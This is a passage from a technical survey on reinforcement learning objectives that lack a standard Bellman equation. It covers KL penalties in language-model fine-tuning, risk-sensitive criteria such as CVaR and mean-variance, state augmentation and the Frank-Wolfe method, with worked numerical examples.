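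By the chain rule, which *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses, the joint entropy of states and actions equals the state entropy plus the expected action entropy. In the table, 0.230 + 0.069 = 0.300, up to rounding. The joint entropy fails the test because it includes the state entropy.

Neu and colleagues worked out what replaces the Bellman equation in that case. They consider the long-run average reward, and penalise the divergence of d from a reference occupancy measure d_ref. The problem still yields one number V(s) per state, but these numbers together minimise

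τ log Σₛₐ d_ref(s,a) exp(A(s,a)/τ), where A(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

A single logarithm covers all state-action pairs, so the problem does not split into one equation per state. Minimising this expression is still a convex problem, which a solver can handle if the state space is small. When Neu and colleagues penalise only the divergence between action probabilities, each state has its own logarithm and they recover a soft Bellman equation.

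### KL penalties in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with an objective that passes the scaling test. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as an undiscounted MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward arrives at the end, for example from a model trained to predict human preferences. The language model could raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward model, so developers typically subtract a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from a reference model, often the version from before this stage of training (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

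This penalty is common but not universal. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls it ubiquitous, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without it, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better results without it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty because it stabilised training, but found that it came to dominate the loss, and periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. This is similar to the moving reference in the grid world.

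The developers define the penalty on whole responses, not on states. But the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and Brown and colleagues note that the KL divergence between responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The Bellman equation is then

V(s) = τ log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ),

and the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ). In the state with rewards 1 and 0, suppose the reference chooses the first action with probability 0.1. At τ = 1 the optimal policy raises this to 0.232, and at τ = 0.1 to 0.9996. A uniform reference gives 0.731 again at τ = 1, and Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, accordingly treat entropy regularisation as a special case of the KL penalty.

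When the model only writes text, the transitions are deterministic and the recursion has a closed form. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that V(s) is then τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/τ), where R is the final reward and the average is over the ways the reference model would finish the text. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each whole response by exp(R/τ) and rescales. The closed form can fail when the model calls tools with random results. Suppose the model's only option is a tool that succeeds half the time and gives a reward of 1 when it does. The Bellman equation averages over the tool's results with their true probabilities and gives the correct value, ½. At τ = 1 the closed form gives 0.620, because it raises the probability of success to 0.731, and the model cannot change that probability.

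Because the equation holds, algorithms based on action values can work here, although Milosevic and Scherf rule out Q-learning for nonlinear utilities in general. Brown and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters this way on summarisation and dialogue. The method optimised the objective about as well as PPO, the standard policy gradient method for this task, and another language model used as a judge preferred its answers more often than PPO's.

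Many implementations nevertheless leave out part of what the recursion carries back. GRPO, a widely used method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other, usually adds an estimate of the KL penalty at each token to the training loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ignores how a token affects the penalties on later tokens by changing the text that follows. The agent with probability 0.475 in the two-step example makes the same omission. The paper's method adds the later penalties to each token's signal. In the main experiment with a large model, this raised the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

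Shah and colleagues tested where to place the penalty by training a seven-billion-parameter model and an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Subtracting the log-ratio between the model and the reference from the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and it produced better models on both mathematics and college science questions. GRPO usually estimates the penalty in the loss, which gives a biased gradient, although training stayed stable.

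GRPO departs from the expected sum in a second way, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. Yao and colleagues show that when answers are either right or wrong, this amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a right answer. This function increases with p, so the best policy does not change if there is no KL penalty and the model can treat each prompt separately. A KL penalty does change the best policy, because a right answer then has a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)) relative to the penalty. That weight is 2 when the model is right half the time and 3.3 when it is right one time in ten. The value of a partial answer therefore depends on how often the model's other answers to the same prompt are right, and a recursion with a fixed reward cannot take this into account.

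## Objectives on the distribution of returns

Action entropy and state entropy depend on how often a policy visits each state and action, but many practical goals depend on how the return varies from run to run. For instance, a stormwater reservoir should store water for generating electricity but must almost never overflow. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) places such goals between planning for the average outcome, which ignores rare disasters, and planning for the worst outcome, which can give policies too cautious to use.

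Consider a policy whose return is 0 on 10% of runs, 5 on 40% and 10 on 50%. Its mean return is 7. Other objectives summarise the same distribution differently:

- The threshold probability is the chance that the return reaches a target. For a target of 5 it is 0.9.
- Expected utility is the mean of f(return) for some function f. With the square root, which makes extra reward count for less as the total grows, it is 2.48, while a certain 7 would score 2.65. The threshold probability is the case where f jumps from 0 to 1 at the target.
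- Mean minus variance subtracts the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 11, so the score is −4. Users often multiply the variance by a weight.
- CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 0.2 the worst fifth contains all the 0s and an equal number of 5s, so the CVaR is 2.5.

The occupancy measure d does not determine any of these except the mean. Suppose the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and one gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Both lead to a state M, where the agent chooses a reward of 0 or 1 and the run ends. One policy tosses a coin at M, and another chooses the reward it did not receive earlier. Both policies choose each reward at M with overall probability ½, so they have the same d. The coin gives totals of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, while the policy with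 memory always gives a total of 1. No stationary policy has a variance of 0 here, so memory can now help.

### When the reward so far matters

Suppose the agent is equally likely to arrive at M with a total of 0 or 1. It can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The goal is a total of at least 2.

A policy that ignores the total succeeds half the time. The sure reward is enough only if the agent already has 1, which happens half the time. The gamble also succeeds half the time, because the agent needs it to pay 2 whether its total is 0 or 1. Choosing randomly between the two actions therefore gives ½ as well. A policy that uses the total can take the gamble at 0 and the sure reward at 1, so it succeeds with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75.

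A recursion on M alone scores each action by the chance that the remaining reward reaches 2. This is 0 for the sure reward and ½ for the gamble, so the recursion always selects the gamble. But if the agent already holds a reward of 1, the chances of reaching a total of 2 are 1 and ½, so the sure reward is better. M lacks what Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, call the translation property. This property requires that if one return distribution scores higher than another, adding the same constant to both does not make it score lower.

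### When other branches matter

Suppose the objective is the mean return minus its variance. The agent moves to A or B with equal probability. At A the return is 0, and at B the agent can choose a return of 3 or 0.

From B alone, taking 3 scores 3 and taking 0 scores 0. From the start, taking 3 gives a total of 0 or 3 with equal probability, so the mean is 1.5, the variance is 2.25 and the score is −0.75. Taking 0 scores 0, so it is better. If the reward at A is 3 instead, taking 3 at B scores 3 from the start, and taking 0 scores −0.75. The best action at B changes although nothing at B or after it has changed, as it did when the goal was the entropy of the final state.

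Remembering the reward so far does not help, because the agent arrives at B with 0 in both versions. The agent needs to know how the other branch turned out on other runs. The example violates what Marthe and colleagues call the independence property. If one return distribution scores higher than another, this property requires that it still score higher after we mix each, in the same proportion, with the same third distribution. In the example, the third distribution is A's payment of 0.

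The plan to take 0 is odd in itself, since taking 3 would never have left the agent worse off. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) acknowledge that the objective sometimes leads to counterintuitive policies, but note that it remains important in financial decisions.

Mean minus variance breaks only the independence property. It keeps the translation property because adding a constant to every total raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. A threshold probability is an average of the threshold probabilities on each branch, so it has the independence property and breaks only translation.

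### Which objectives the recursion can optimise

One might hope to avoid both failures by storing more than one number per state. Marthe and colleagues consider the most generous version of this idea, a recursion that stores the entire distribution of the remaining return for each state and action. It works backwards from the end and keeps, in each state, the action whose distribution scores highest. They ask for which objectives this procedure finds an optimal policy in every MDP, and prove that the only ones are the mean and the exponential utility

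U(Z) = (1/λ) log E[ exp(λZ) ],

where Z is the return. A negative λ makes the agent avoid risk and a positive λ makes it seek risk. Any objective that always ranks distributions in the same order as one of these also qualifies.

The proof begins by showing that such an objective must have both properties. The recursion fixes the action in a state without information about the reward so far or about other branches, so neither may affect the choice. A classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then says that any continuous objective with the independence property ranks distributions by the mean of f(Z) for some function f. The translation property narrows down f. Shifting all returns by c must not change the ranking, so the utility functions f(x) and f(x + c) must rank all distributions alike. This happens only when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

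f(x + c) = a(c) f(x) + b(c).

The only continuous functions that satisfy this for every c, apart from constants, are straight lines and exponentials.

| Objective | Can the reward so far change the best action? | Can other branches change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | no | no |
| Exponential utility | no | no |
| Threshold probability | yes | no |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes |
| CVaR | no | yes |
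| Quantile, such as the median | no | yes |

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the better choice under CVaR depends on the returns in another branch. With α = ½, CVaR is the mean of the worst half of returns, so a certain 0 has a CVaR of 0 and an even chance of −1 or 2 has a CVaR of −1. Now suppose that half of all runs go to another branch that pays 2. The certain 0 still gives a CVaR of 0, but with the gamble the worst half of runs is an equal mix of −1s and 2s, so the CVaR is 0.5 and the gamble is better.

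The theorem covers continuous objectives, meaning that moving a little probability a small distance changes the score only a little. Quantiles are not continuous, but Marthe and colleagues point out that quantiles are ruled out anyway because they lack the independence property. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of steps and no discounting. With discounting, the agent multiplies the remaining return by γ before adding it to the past return, which can change how the exponential utility ranks return distributions. A recursion still works if λ shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, so the agent becomes less sensitive to risk as the run goes on. The resulting policy depends on time as well as state.

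Distributional reinforcement learning methods learn the distribution of the return instead of its mean, and some choose actions by CVaR or a similar score at every update. Marthe and colleagues' result means that such an algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy for that score. In some experiments, however, these algorithms reached a higher expected return than algorithms that use the mean, or reached it faster. Learning distributions may also make training with neural networks more stable.

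Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. A recursion can carry the mean and mean square of the remaining return together, and these give the variance at the start. In the example with branches A and B, this method would give the correct −0.75 for the policy that takes 3, but it would not show at B that the policy is a bad one. For CVaR, Marthe and colleagues approximate each distribution by N quantiles and prove that the error grows at most quadratically with the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a test on a chain of 70 steps with 1,000 quantiles, the error did grow quadratically.

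### The exponential recursion

Howard and James Matheson published the recursion for exponential utility in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Without discounting, and with rewards that depend only on the state and action, it reads

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + (1/λ) log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(λ V(s′)) }.

Exponential utility has a Bellman recursion because exp(λ(r + Z)) = exp(λr) × exp(λZ), where r is the reward so far and Z is the return still to come. The reward so far multiplies every option's score by the same positive factor, so it cannot change their ranking. The mean of exp(λZ) before a chance event is also the probability-weighted average of its means after each outcome, so each outcome contributes separately.

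With λ = −1, the gamble on 0 or 2 is worth −log(½ + ½e⁻²) = 0.566, and the sure reward is worth 1. If the agent already holds 1, these values become 1.566 and 2, so the gap between them stays the same. In the problem with branches A and B, taking 3 is worth 3 when evaluated at B and 0.645 when evaluated from the start. Taking 0 is worth 0 in both cases, so the agent prefers to take 3 both when it plans and when it reaches B.

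*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) describes exponential utility as a tractable approximation to a mean–variance goal. When λ is near 0, its certainty equivalent is close to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. For an even chance of 0 or 3, both are about 1.39 at λ = −0.1. At λ = −2 the approximation is poor, because the certainty equivalent is 0.345 but the mean minus the variance is −0.75. An agent maximising the mean minus the variance would therefore choose a certain 0 over this gamble, which never returns less than 0, while an agent with exponential utility would take the gamble.

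Exponential utility has only one adjustable parameter, λ. For a given λ, the agent treats a gamble the same way regardless of how much reward it has already earned, so it cannot pursue a goal such as reaching a total return of 2.

The soft Bellman equation for action entropy also uses a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but it sums over the agent's own actions, whereas the sum here is over chance events that the agent does not control. Confusing the two sums is why the closed form for language models valued a tool that succeeds half the time at 0.620. That is the exponential utility of the tool's result at λ = 1, which is its worth to a risk-seeking agent.

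### Adding the reward so far to the state

A recursion can optimise any expected utility if the state includes the reward so far. In the example with the target of 2, M becomes two states, "M with 0" and "M with 1". Their values are ½ and 1, and the average at the start is 0.75. In general, let c be the reward so far. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting,

V(s,c) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′, c + r(s,a)),

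with V(s,c) = f(c) at the end of the run. This is an ordinary MDP in which the only reward is f(c), paid at the end. An optimal policy therefore needs no memory beyond c, and no randomness. The result does not contradict the theorem on exponential utility, which concerns recursions on the original states.

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) established the idea by using it to minimise the CVaR of a total cost. Others have since extended it to general expected utilities and to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains why one extra number, the reward so far, is enough. The objective depends on the distribution of returns as seen from the start, and the reward so far lets the agent determine how its next action will change that distribution.

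The amount of computation depends on how many values c can take. With 20 states, 100 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, there are at most 20 × 101 = 2,020 augmented states. When rewards are arbitrary real numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and a program has to round them to a grid. Learning from experience is also harder, because the agent receives its only reward at the end of the run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that practitioners often use heuristics such as capping the rewards or designing a special training curriculum. The paper instead derives a new Bellman operator from a different formula for CVaR.

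Adding c to the state does not solve the problem with branches A and B. The agent reaches B with c = 0 whether the reward in A is 0 or 3, so the augmented state is the same in both versions, but the best action differs. This happens because c records only the reward so far in the current run, while the variance depends on how returns differ across runs.

The state in a recursion for such goals has to be the whole distribution over augmented states, as in mean field reinforcement learning. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) constructs this larger MDP for general objectives on the distribution of the accumulated reward. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) uses a similar construction and policy gradients to steer the accumulated reward towards a prescribed distribution. In the problem with A and B, the larger state would be "½ on A with 0, ½ on B with 0", and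 the agent would choose a rule for both branches at once.

### Recursions over return distributions

Pires and colleagues combine the augmented state with the recursion that stores whole distributions. They call the extra number the stock. With discounting it changes after each reward r according to

c′ = (c + r) / γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as future rewards. Suppose γ = ½ and the agent needs a total of 3, so it starts with a stock of −3. After a reward of 1 it still needs 2, but each later reward counts for half, so it has to collect 4, which matches the formula's (−3 + 1)/½ = −4. In general, the stock at time t plus the remaining return equals γ⁻ᵗ times the sum of the starting stock and the whole return. Since γ⁻ᵗ depends only on the time, an agent that controls the distribution of the stock plus the remaining return also controls the distribution of the starting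 stock plus the whole return.

The recursion then stores the distribution of the remaining return for each state and stock, and selects the action for which the distribution of stock plus remaining return scores highest. When a run has a fixed number of steps, it succeeds under two conditions:

- Indifference to mixtures requires that if one collection of return distributions scores at least as high as another from every state and stock, it still does when chance picks the state and stock. Mean minus variance violates this at A and B.
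- Indifference to γ requires that multiplying all returns by γ never reverses a ranking.

Pires and colleagues also prove that both conditions are necessary. If an objective violates either, there is an MDP in which choosing the best-scoring action at every step gives a suboptimal policy, even when the lookahead uses an optimal return distribution. The translation property is no longer required because the stock already includes the constant.

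Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures. Without discounting, the condition on γ holds trivially, so the recursion can optimise any expected utility over a fixed number of steps. With discounting, f must satisfy f(γx) = αf(x) + (1−α)f(0) for some α above 0 and at most 1. This holds for −|x| with α = γ, for −x² with α = γ², and for a step function that jumps at 0 with α = 1. It does not hold if the jump is at any other point, but the designer can usually move the jump to 0 by changing the starting stock. For utilities that meet the condition, a reward at every step can also replace the single reward at the end. Without discounting, the reward at each step is the change in f, and these changes add up to the final value of f minus the first.

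Runs without a fixed end need a further condition, as another of their examples shows. In a single state, the agent can wait for a reward of 0, or stop and take 1. The goal is to maximise the probability that the discounted return is above 0. Stopping after any number of steps guarantees this, so waiting once more never lowers the score, and the recursion may select "wait" every time. The agent then never stops, and the probability is 0. Pires and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the objective to be Lipschitz, which means that the scores of two distributions differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The step function is not Lipschitz, because moving a return from just below 0 to just above it changes the score by 1. They leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

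With the stock, the recursion can optimise slightly more than expected utilities. Over a fixed number of steps without discounting, it can optimise an objective that is 1 if the return is certain to be at least 0 and 0 otherwise. No expected utility ranks distributions this way, because this objective gives the same score to a small chance of a loss as to a large one. In discounted problems without a fixed end, an objective that is Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures must be an expected utility, so neither CVaR nor the distance to a target distribution has a guarantee there. The distance to a target, for example, is not indifferent to mixtures. If the target is a fair coin between 0 and 1, a certain 0 and a certain 1 score equally badly, but an even mixture of the two matches the target exactly.

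To test these ideas, Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN by adding the stock as an input to the neural network of an existing deep Q-learning method that predicts quantiles of the return. The agent learned several such goals in small gridworlds. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could obtain various scores within a range, and the user chose the score by setting the starting stock. An ordinary reward would probably have required a separate reward function for each score.

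### CVaR as a search over thresholds

CVaR is not an expected utility, but it is the best of a family of them. For any threshold z, the shortfall of a return Z is z − Z if Z is below z, and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR(Z) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[shortfall below z] },

and a maximising z is the α-quantile of the return. To find the best policy we maximise over both the policy and z, and two maximisations can go in either order. We can therefore fix z, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and then search for the best z. For a fixed z, the shortfall is a function of the total, so the recursion on augmented states applies. Bäuerle and Ott carry the threshold itself as the extra number. After a reward r, the threshold for the rest of the run is z − r, or (z − r)/γ with discounting.

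*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this search. The agent starts in C or D with equal probability. D gives a reward of 10. At C the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The goal is to maximise the CVaR at α = ½, so the score is z minus twice the expected shortfall below z.

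| Threshold z | Expected shortfall at C, gamble | Expected shortfall at C, sure 0 | Shortfall at D | Score with the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 36 | 40 | 30 | −26 |

The highest score is 0, which the agent gets by taking the sure 0, and this is the correct choice. Gambling has a higher expected return, 25 against 5, but the worst half of its runs averages −14. At z = 40, gambling is the better action at C because taking the sure 0 is then certain to fail. The choice of threshold gives the agent at C information about D that it would otherwise lack.

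Searching over z takes little compute compared with the recursion. Pires and colleagues prove that a grid over the starting stock gives a near-optimal CVaR, though the user has to choose the limits of the grid. If the return is bounded, z can stay within the same bounds. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) restricts z this way, with rewards learned from partly corrupted human judgements. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also tracks the accumulated cost, for risk measures applied once to the total.

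Fixing the threshold also removes the time inconsistency of CVaR. An agent that recomputed the CVaR at the same α in every state could abandon its plan, but the original plan stays optimal for an agent that carries the threshold forward and updates it with each reward. When Bäuerle and Ott made the agent more risk-averse in a repeated casino game, the distribution of its final capital narrowed and its probability of ruin fell.

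The same approach handles the variance, because the variance is the smallest value of E[(Z − m)²] over all numbers m. Mean minus variance is therefore the maximum over m of E[Z − (Z − m)²], which is an expected utility for a fixed m. In the problem with branches A and B, when m = 0, taking 3 is worth −6 and taking 0 is worth 0. The agent therefore takes 0 and the overall score is 0, and no other m gives a higher score. If A pays 3 instead, the best m is 3, the agent takes 3, and the score is 3.

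Augmenting the state does not make the problem easy in general, because the augmented state may have very many values. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the highest mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard in some cases, so no efficient algorithm is known for them. Earlier papers often studied a different problem. Some considered the variance of the reward per step in the long run, and others minimised the variance only among policies with the highest mean, which leaves an ordinary MDP. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found no efficient earlier method for the mean and variance of the total reward over a fixed number of steps.

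### The dispute over risk levels

The threshold can be any real number, so it is awkward to put on a grid. Another method instead tracks a risk level between 0 and 1. It uses a second formula for CVaR, in which an adversary changes the probabilities of the outcomes to make the expected return as low as possible. The adversary may multiply each probability by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. It therefore puts all the weight on the worst fraction α of the runs, and the resulting expected return is the CVaR.

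The adversary can do this one step at a time. In the example with α = ½, it first chooses a weight w for C and 1 − w for D. The factor it has used up on C is w/½, and the risk level at C becomes ½ × w/½ = w. The CVaR of a policy is then the minimum over w of

w × (CVaR at C with level w) + (1 − w) × 10.

This formula is correct for any fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. For the sure 0 it gives 10 − 10w, which has a minimum of 0 at w = 1. For the gamble it gives the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50, which has a minimum of −14 at w = 0.4.

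In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed optimising the policy in the same recursion, by letting the agent choose the best action at C for every risk level. This puts the agent's maximisation inside the adversary's minimisation, so the agent can respond to w. The sure 0 is better for w up to 0.6, and the gamble is better above that. The adversary minimises the value at w = 0.6, where it is 4, but no policy has a CVaR above 0. The two actions at C tie at level 0.6, and an agent that breaks the tie by gambling ends up with −14. Hau and colleagues, who constructed the example, show that a finer grid of risk levels cannot remove the error, and they list several later algorithms that have the same error. They suspect that it went unnoticed because the recursion is correct for evaluating a policy.

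The quantile, called value at risk in finance, has a correct recursion over risk levels because its formula is a maximum over the weights, and swapping two maximisations does not change the result. The method of thresholds also remains correct because it never swaps a maximum with a minimum.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the error to the evaluation of policies that depend on the risk level. They prove that the recursion never understates the true CVaR of such a policy, and they give the exact condition under which it overstates the CVaR. The adversary's best weights imply a risk level for every state on every run, and the recursion is accurate only if those levels can be made consistent with the actions the agent took.

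In the example, the recursion returns a policy that picks the sure 0 at level 0.6 or below and the gamble above it. An agent that starts with α = ½ reaches C at level 0.6 and takes the sure 0, so its true CVaR is 0. The adversary can attain this value only by putting all its weight on C, which raises the level there to 1. At level 1 the policy gambles, for an expected 40. The recursion therefore assigns this attack a value of 40 and discards it, although the real agent takes the sure 0 and the attack gives the true value.

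Godbout and Durand disprove the hope that one policy over risk levels could be optimal for every starting α. In their version of the example, which has a third action at C, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach C at level 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a policy for each risk level of interest. The recursion over thresholds avoids this conflict because its table of expected shortfalls does not depend on α. If a program computes the table for all thresholds, it can read off an optimal policy for every α by changing only the starting threshold.

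### Visit frequencies of augmented states

The distribution of the return is not a function of d, but it is a function of the visit frequencies μ(s,c,a) of augmented states and actions. It is even a linear function, because the probability of ending with a total of x is the sum of the final frequencies for which c = x. In the example with the target of 2, the probability of success is

½ μ(M,0,gamble) + μ(M,1,sure) + ½ μ(M,1,gamble).

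Each of the two starting totals has a frequency of ½, so the maximum is ¼ + ½ = 0.75. Any expected utility is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the totals, so it is also linear in μ. Maximising it is therefore a linear programme over a larger polytope.

CVaR and mean minus variance are not linear in μ. The mean and the mean square of the return are linear, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis note, but the variance also contains the square of the mean. CVaR is a maximum over thresholds z of functions linear in μ, and mean minus variance is a maximum over numbers m of such functions, so both are convex in μ. A convex function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, so a deterministic policy on the augmented states is enough.

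Convexity also allows local maxima that are not global, which a concave F would rule out. Suppose that both A and B offer a choice between 3 and 0, and let p be the share of runs on which the agent takes 3. Mean minus variance is then 9p² − 6p, which is 0 at p = 0, falls to −1 at p = ⅓ and rises to 3 at p = 1. A method that improves the policy in small steps from p = 0 stays there, even though always taking 3 is better. Solving a linear problem for each m avoids this, since m = 3 gives p = 1. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) uses occupancy measures in an approximation algorithm for the CVaR of a total cost, with a provable error bound, and notes that this form makes it easy to constrain other expected totals.

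## Frank-Wolfe: solving a sequence of ordinary reward problems

State entropy and closeness to an expert's visit frequencies do not meet the condition for a Bellman equation on the original states, but both are concave functions of the occupancy measure d. An ordinary planner can maximise them by solving a series of problems, each with its own fixed reward. This method is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 and Hazan and colleagues applied to exploration.

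In an earlier example, using the slopes of F as a reward made the agent alternate between "always X" and "always Y" because it replaced its whole policy at every update. Frank-Wolfe keeps the old policies and gives each new one only a share of the runs.

### One iteration

The algorithm maintains a mixture policy, which draws one of several policies at the start of a run and follows it to the end. It begins with any single policy and repeats four steps:

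1. Estimate the occupancy measure d of the current mixture.
2. Compute the gradient ∇F(d), which gives one pseudo-reward for each state-action pair.
3. Find a policy that maximises the expected return under these pseudo-rewards.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with share η, and multiply the shares of the other policies by 1−η.

The occupancy measure of a mixture is the weighted average of its policies' occupancy measures, so the last step moves d to (1−η)d + ηd⁺, where d⁺ is the occupancy measure of the new policy.

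The Bellman equation returns in the planning step. The pseudo-reward depends on d, but d describes the mixture from the previous iteration and does not change while the planner works. With the pseudo-reward frozen, a visit to a state is worth the same however often the new policy goes there, and the equation

V(s) = maxₐ [ ∇F(d)(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

holds as usual. Any method for ordinary problems can solve it, including value iteration, policy iteration, linear programming and deep reinforcement learning. The values are useful for one iteration only, because the next one has a different pseudo-reward.

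Geometrically, the planner finds the corner of the polytope that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient. The algorithm then moves d part of the way towards that corner, so the new point always lies inside the polytope. Ordinary gradient ascent can step outside, and must then move to the nearest point that some policy can achieve.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent can end a run in X, Y or Z, and the goal is to end in each a third of the time. F is the negative squared distance between the agent's frequencies and this target, so the pseudo-reward for a state is 2 × (⅓ − its frequency). The mixture starts with the policy that always ends in X. The step sizes are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, so all policies in the mixture have equal weight.

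| Policies in the mixture | Frequencies of X, Y, Z | Squared distance | Pseudo-rewards | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 | −1.33, 0.67, 0.67 | always Y (tied with Z) |
| 2 | ½, ½, 0 | 0.167 | −0.33, −0.33, 0.67 | always Z |
| 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | always X (all tied) |
| 4 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0.042 | −0.33, 0.17, 0.17 | always Y (tied with Z) |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.027 | −0.13, −0.13, 0.27 | always Z |

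With three policies, the mixture matches the target and every pseudo-reward is 0. All policies then have the same expected return, so the planner may return any of them. Whichever it returns ends in a single state, so giving that policy a quarter of the runs moves the mixture off target again. With n policies, the squared distance from the target is 0 if n is a multiple of 3, and 2/(3n²) otherwise.

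Progress is slow near the optimum because the best mixture lies inside the polytope, while every new policy is a corner. When the slopes are small, moving towards any corner gains little and a long step overshoots, so the steps have to shrink and each one makes less progress.

### Why it converges

The proof by Hazan and colleagues takes a few lines. They assume that F is β-smooth, which means that its slopes change by at most β times the change in d. Over a step of size η, the tangent then overstates the true gain by at most η²β. Let d\* be the best occupancy measure. Then

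F((1−η)d + ηd⁺)
≥ F(d) + η ∇F(d) · (d⁺ − d) − η²β (smoothness)
≥ F(d) + η ∇F(d) · (d\* − d) − η²β (no policy earns more pseudo-reward than d⁺)
≥ F(d) + η [F(d\*) − F(d)] − η²β (tangent bound).

Call F(d\*) − F(d) the gap. Subtracting both ends of the chain from F(d\*) gives

new gap ≤ (1−η) × old gap + η²β.

Each iteration removes a fraction η of the gap and adds at most η²β. After T iterations with the same η, the gap is at most (1−η)ᵀ times the initial gap, plus ηβ. Guaranteeing a small final gap therefore requires a small η, which in turn requires many iterations.

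In practice the agent can neither measure d exactly nor plan perfectly, so Hazan and colleagues state the result in terms of two oracles, meaning subroutines with guaranteed accuracy. The density oracle estimates each entry of d to within ε₀, and the planning oracle returns a policy within ε₁ of the best return. These errors add 2βε₀ + ε₁ to the final gap, however many iterations there are. To bring the gap below ε, they set η = ε₀ = 0.1ε/β and ε₁ = 0.1ε and run

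T ≥ (10β/ε) log(10B/ε)

iterations, where B is the largest possible size of a slope. The number of states does not appear in this bound.

For the example with three final states, β = 2 and B = 4/3, so the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 14,400 iterations. The gap of the equal-share mixture actually stays below 0.01 from the ninth policy on. Shrinking the steps gives a better guarantee. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) restates the standard result that with step size η = 2/(t+1) at iteration t, the gap is at most 2βD²/(t+1), where D is the largest distance between two points of the polytope. For the example this bound is 8/(t+1), which falls to 0.01 after about 800 iterations.

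The tangent bound also gives a stopping rule. The true gap is never larger than ∇F(d) · (d⁺ − d), so the algorithm can compute this bound from the planner's output and stop once it is small enough. With four policies in the example, the bound is 0.25 and the true gap is 0.042. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses this rule in a warehouse problem, with a deep Q-network as the planner for each frozen reward.

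### What entropy costs

Entropy is not smooth, because its slope is infinite for a state that the mixture never visits. Hazan and colleagues replace it with

H_σ(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log( d(s) + σ ),

where σ is a small positive number. The smoothed entropy differs from the true one by at most σ times the number of states |S|, and it is smooth with β = 2/σ. To keep the difference below a fraction of ε, σ has to be proportional to ε/|S|, which makes β proportional to |S|/ε. The number of iterations becomes

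T ≥ (400|S|/ε²) log( log|S| / (0.1ε) ).

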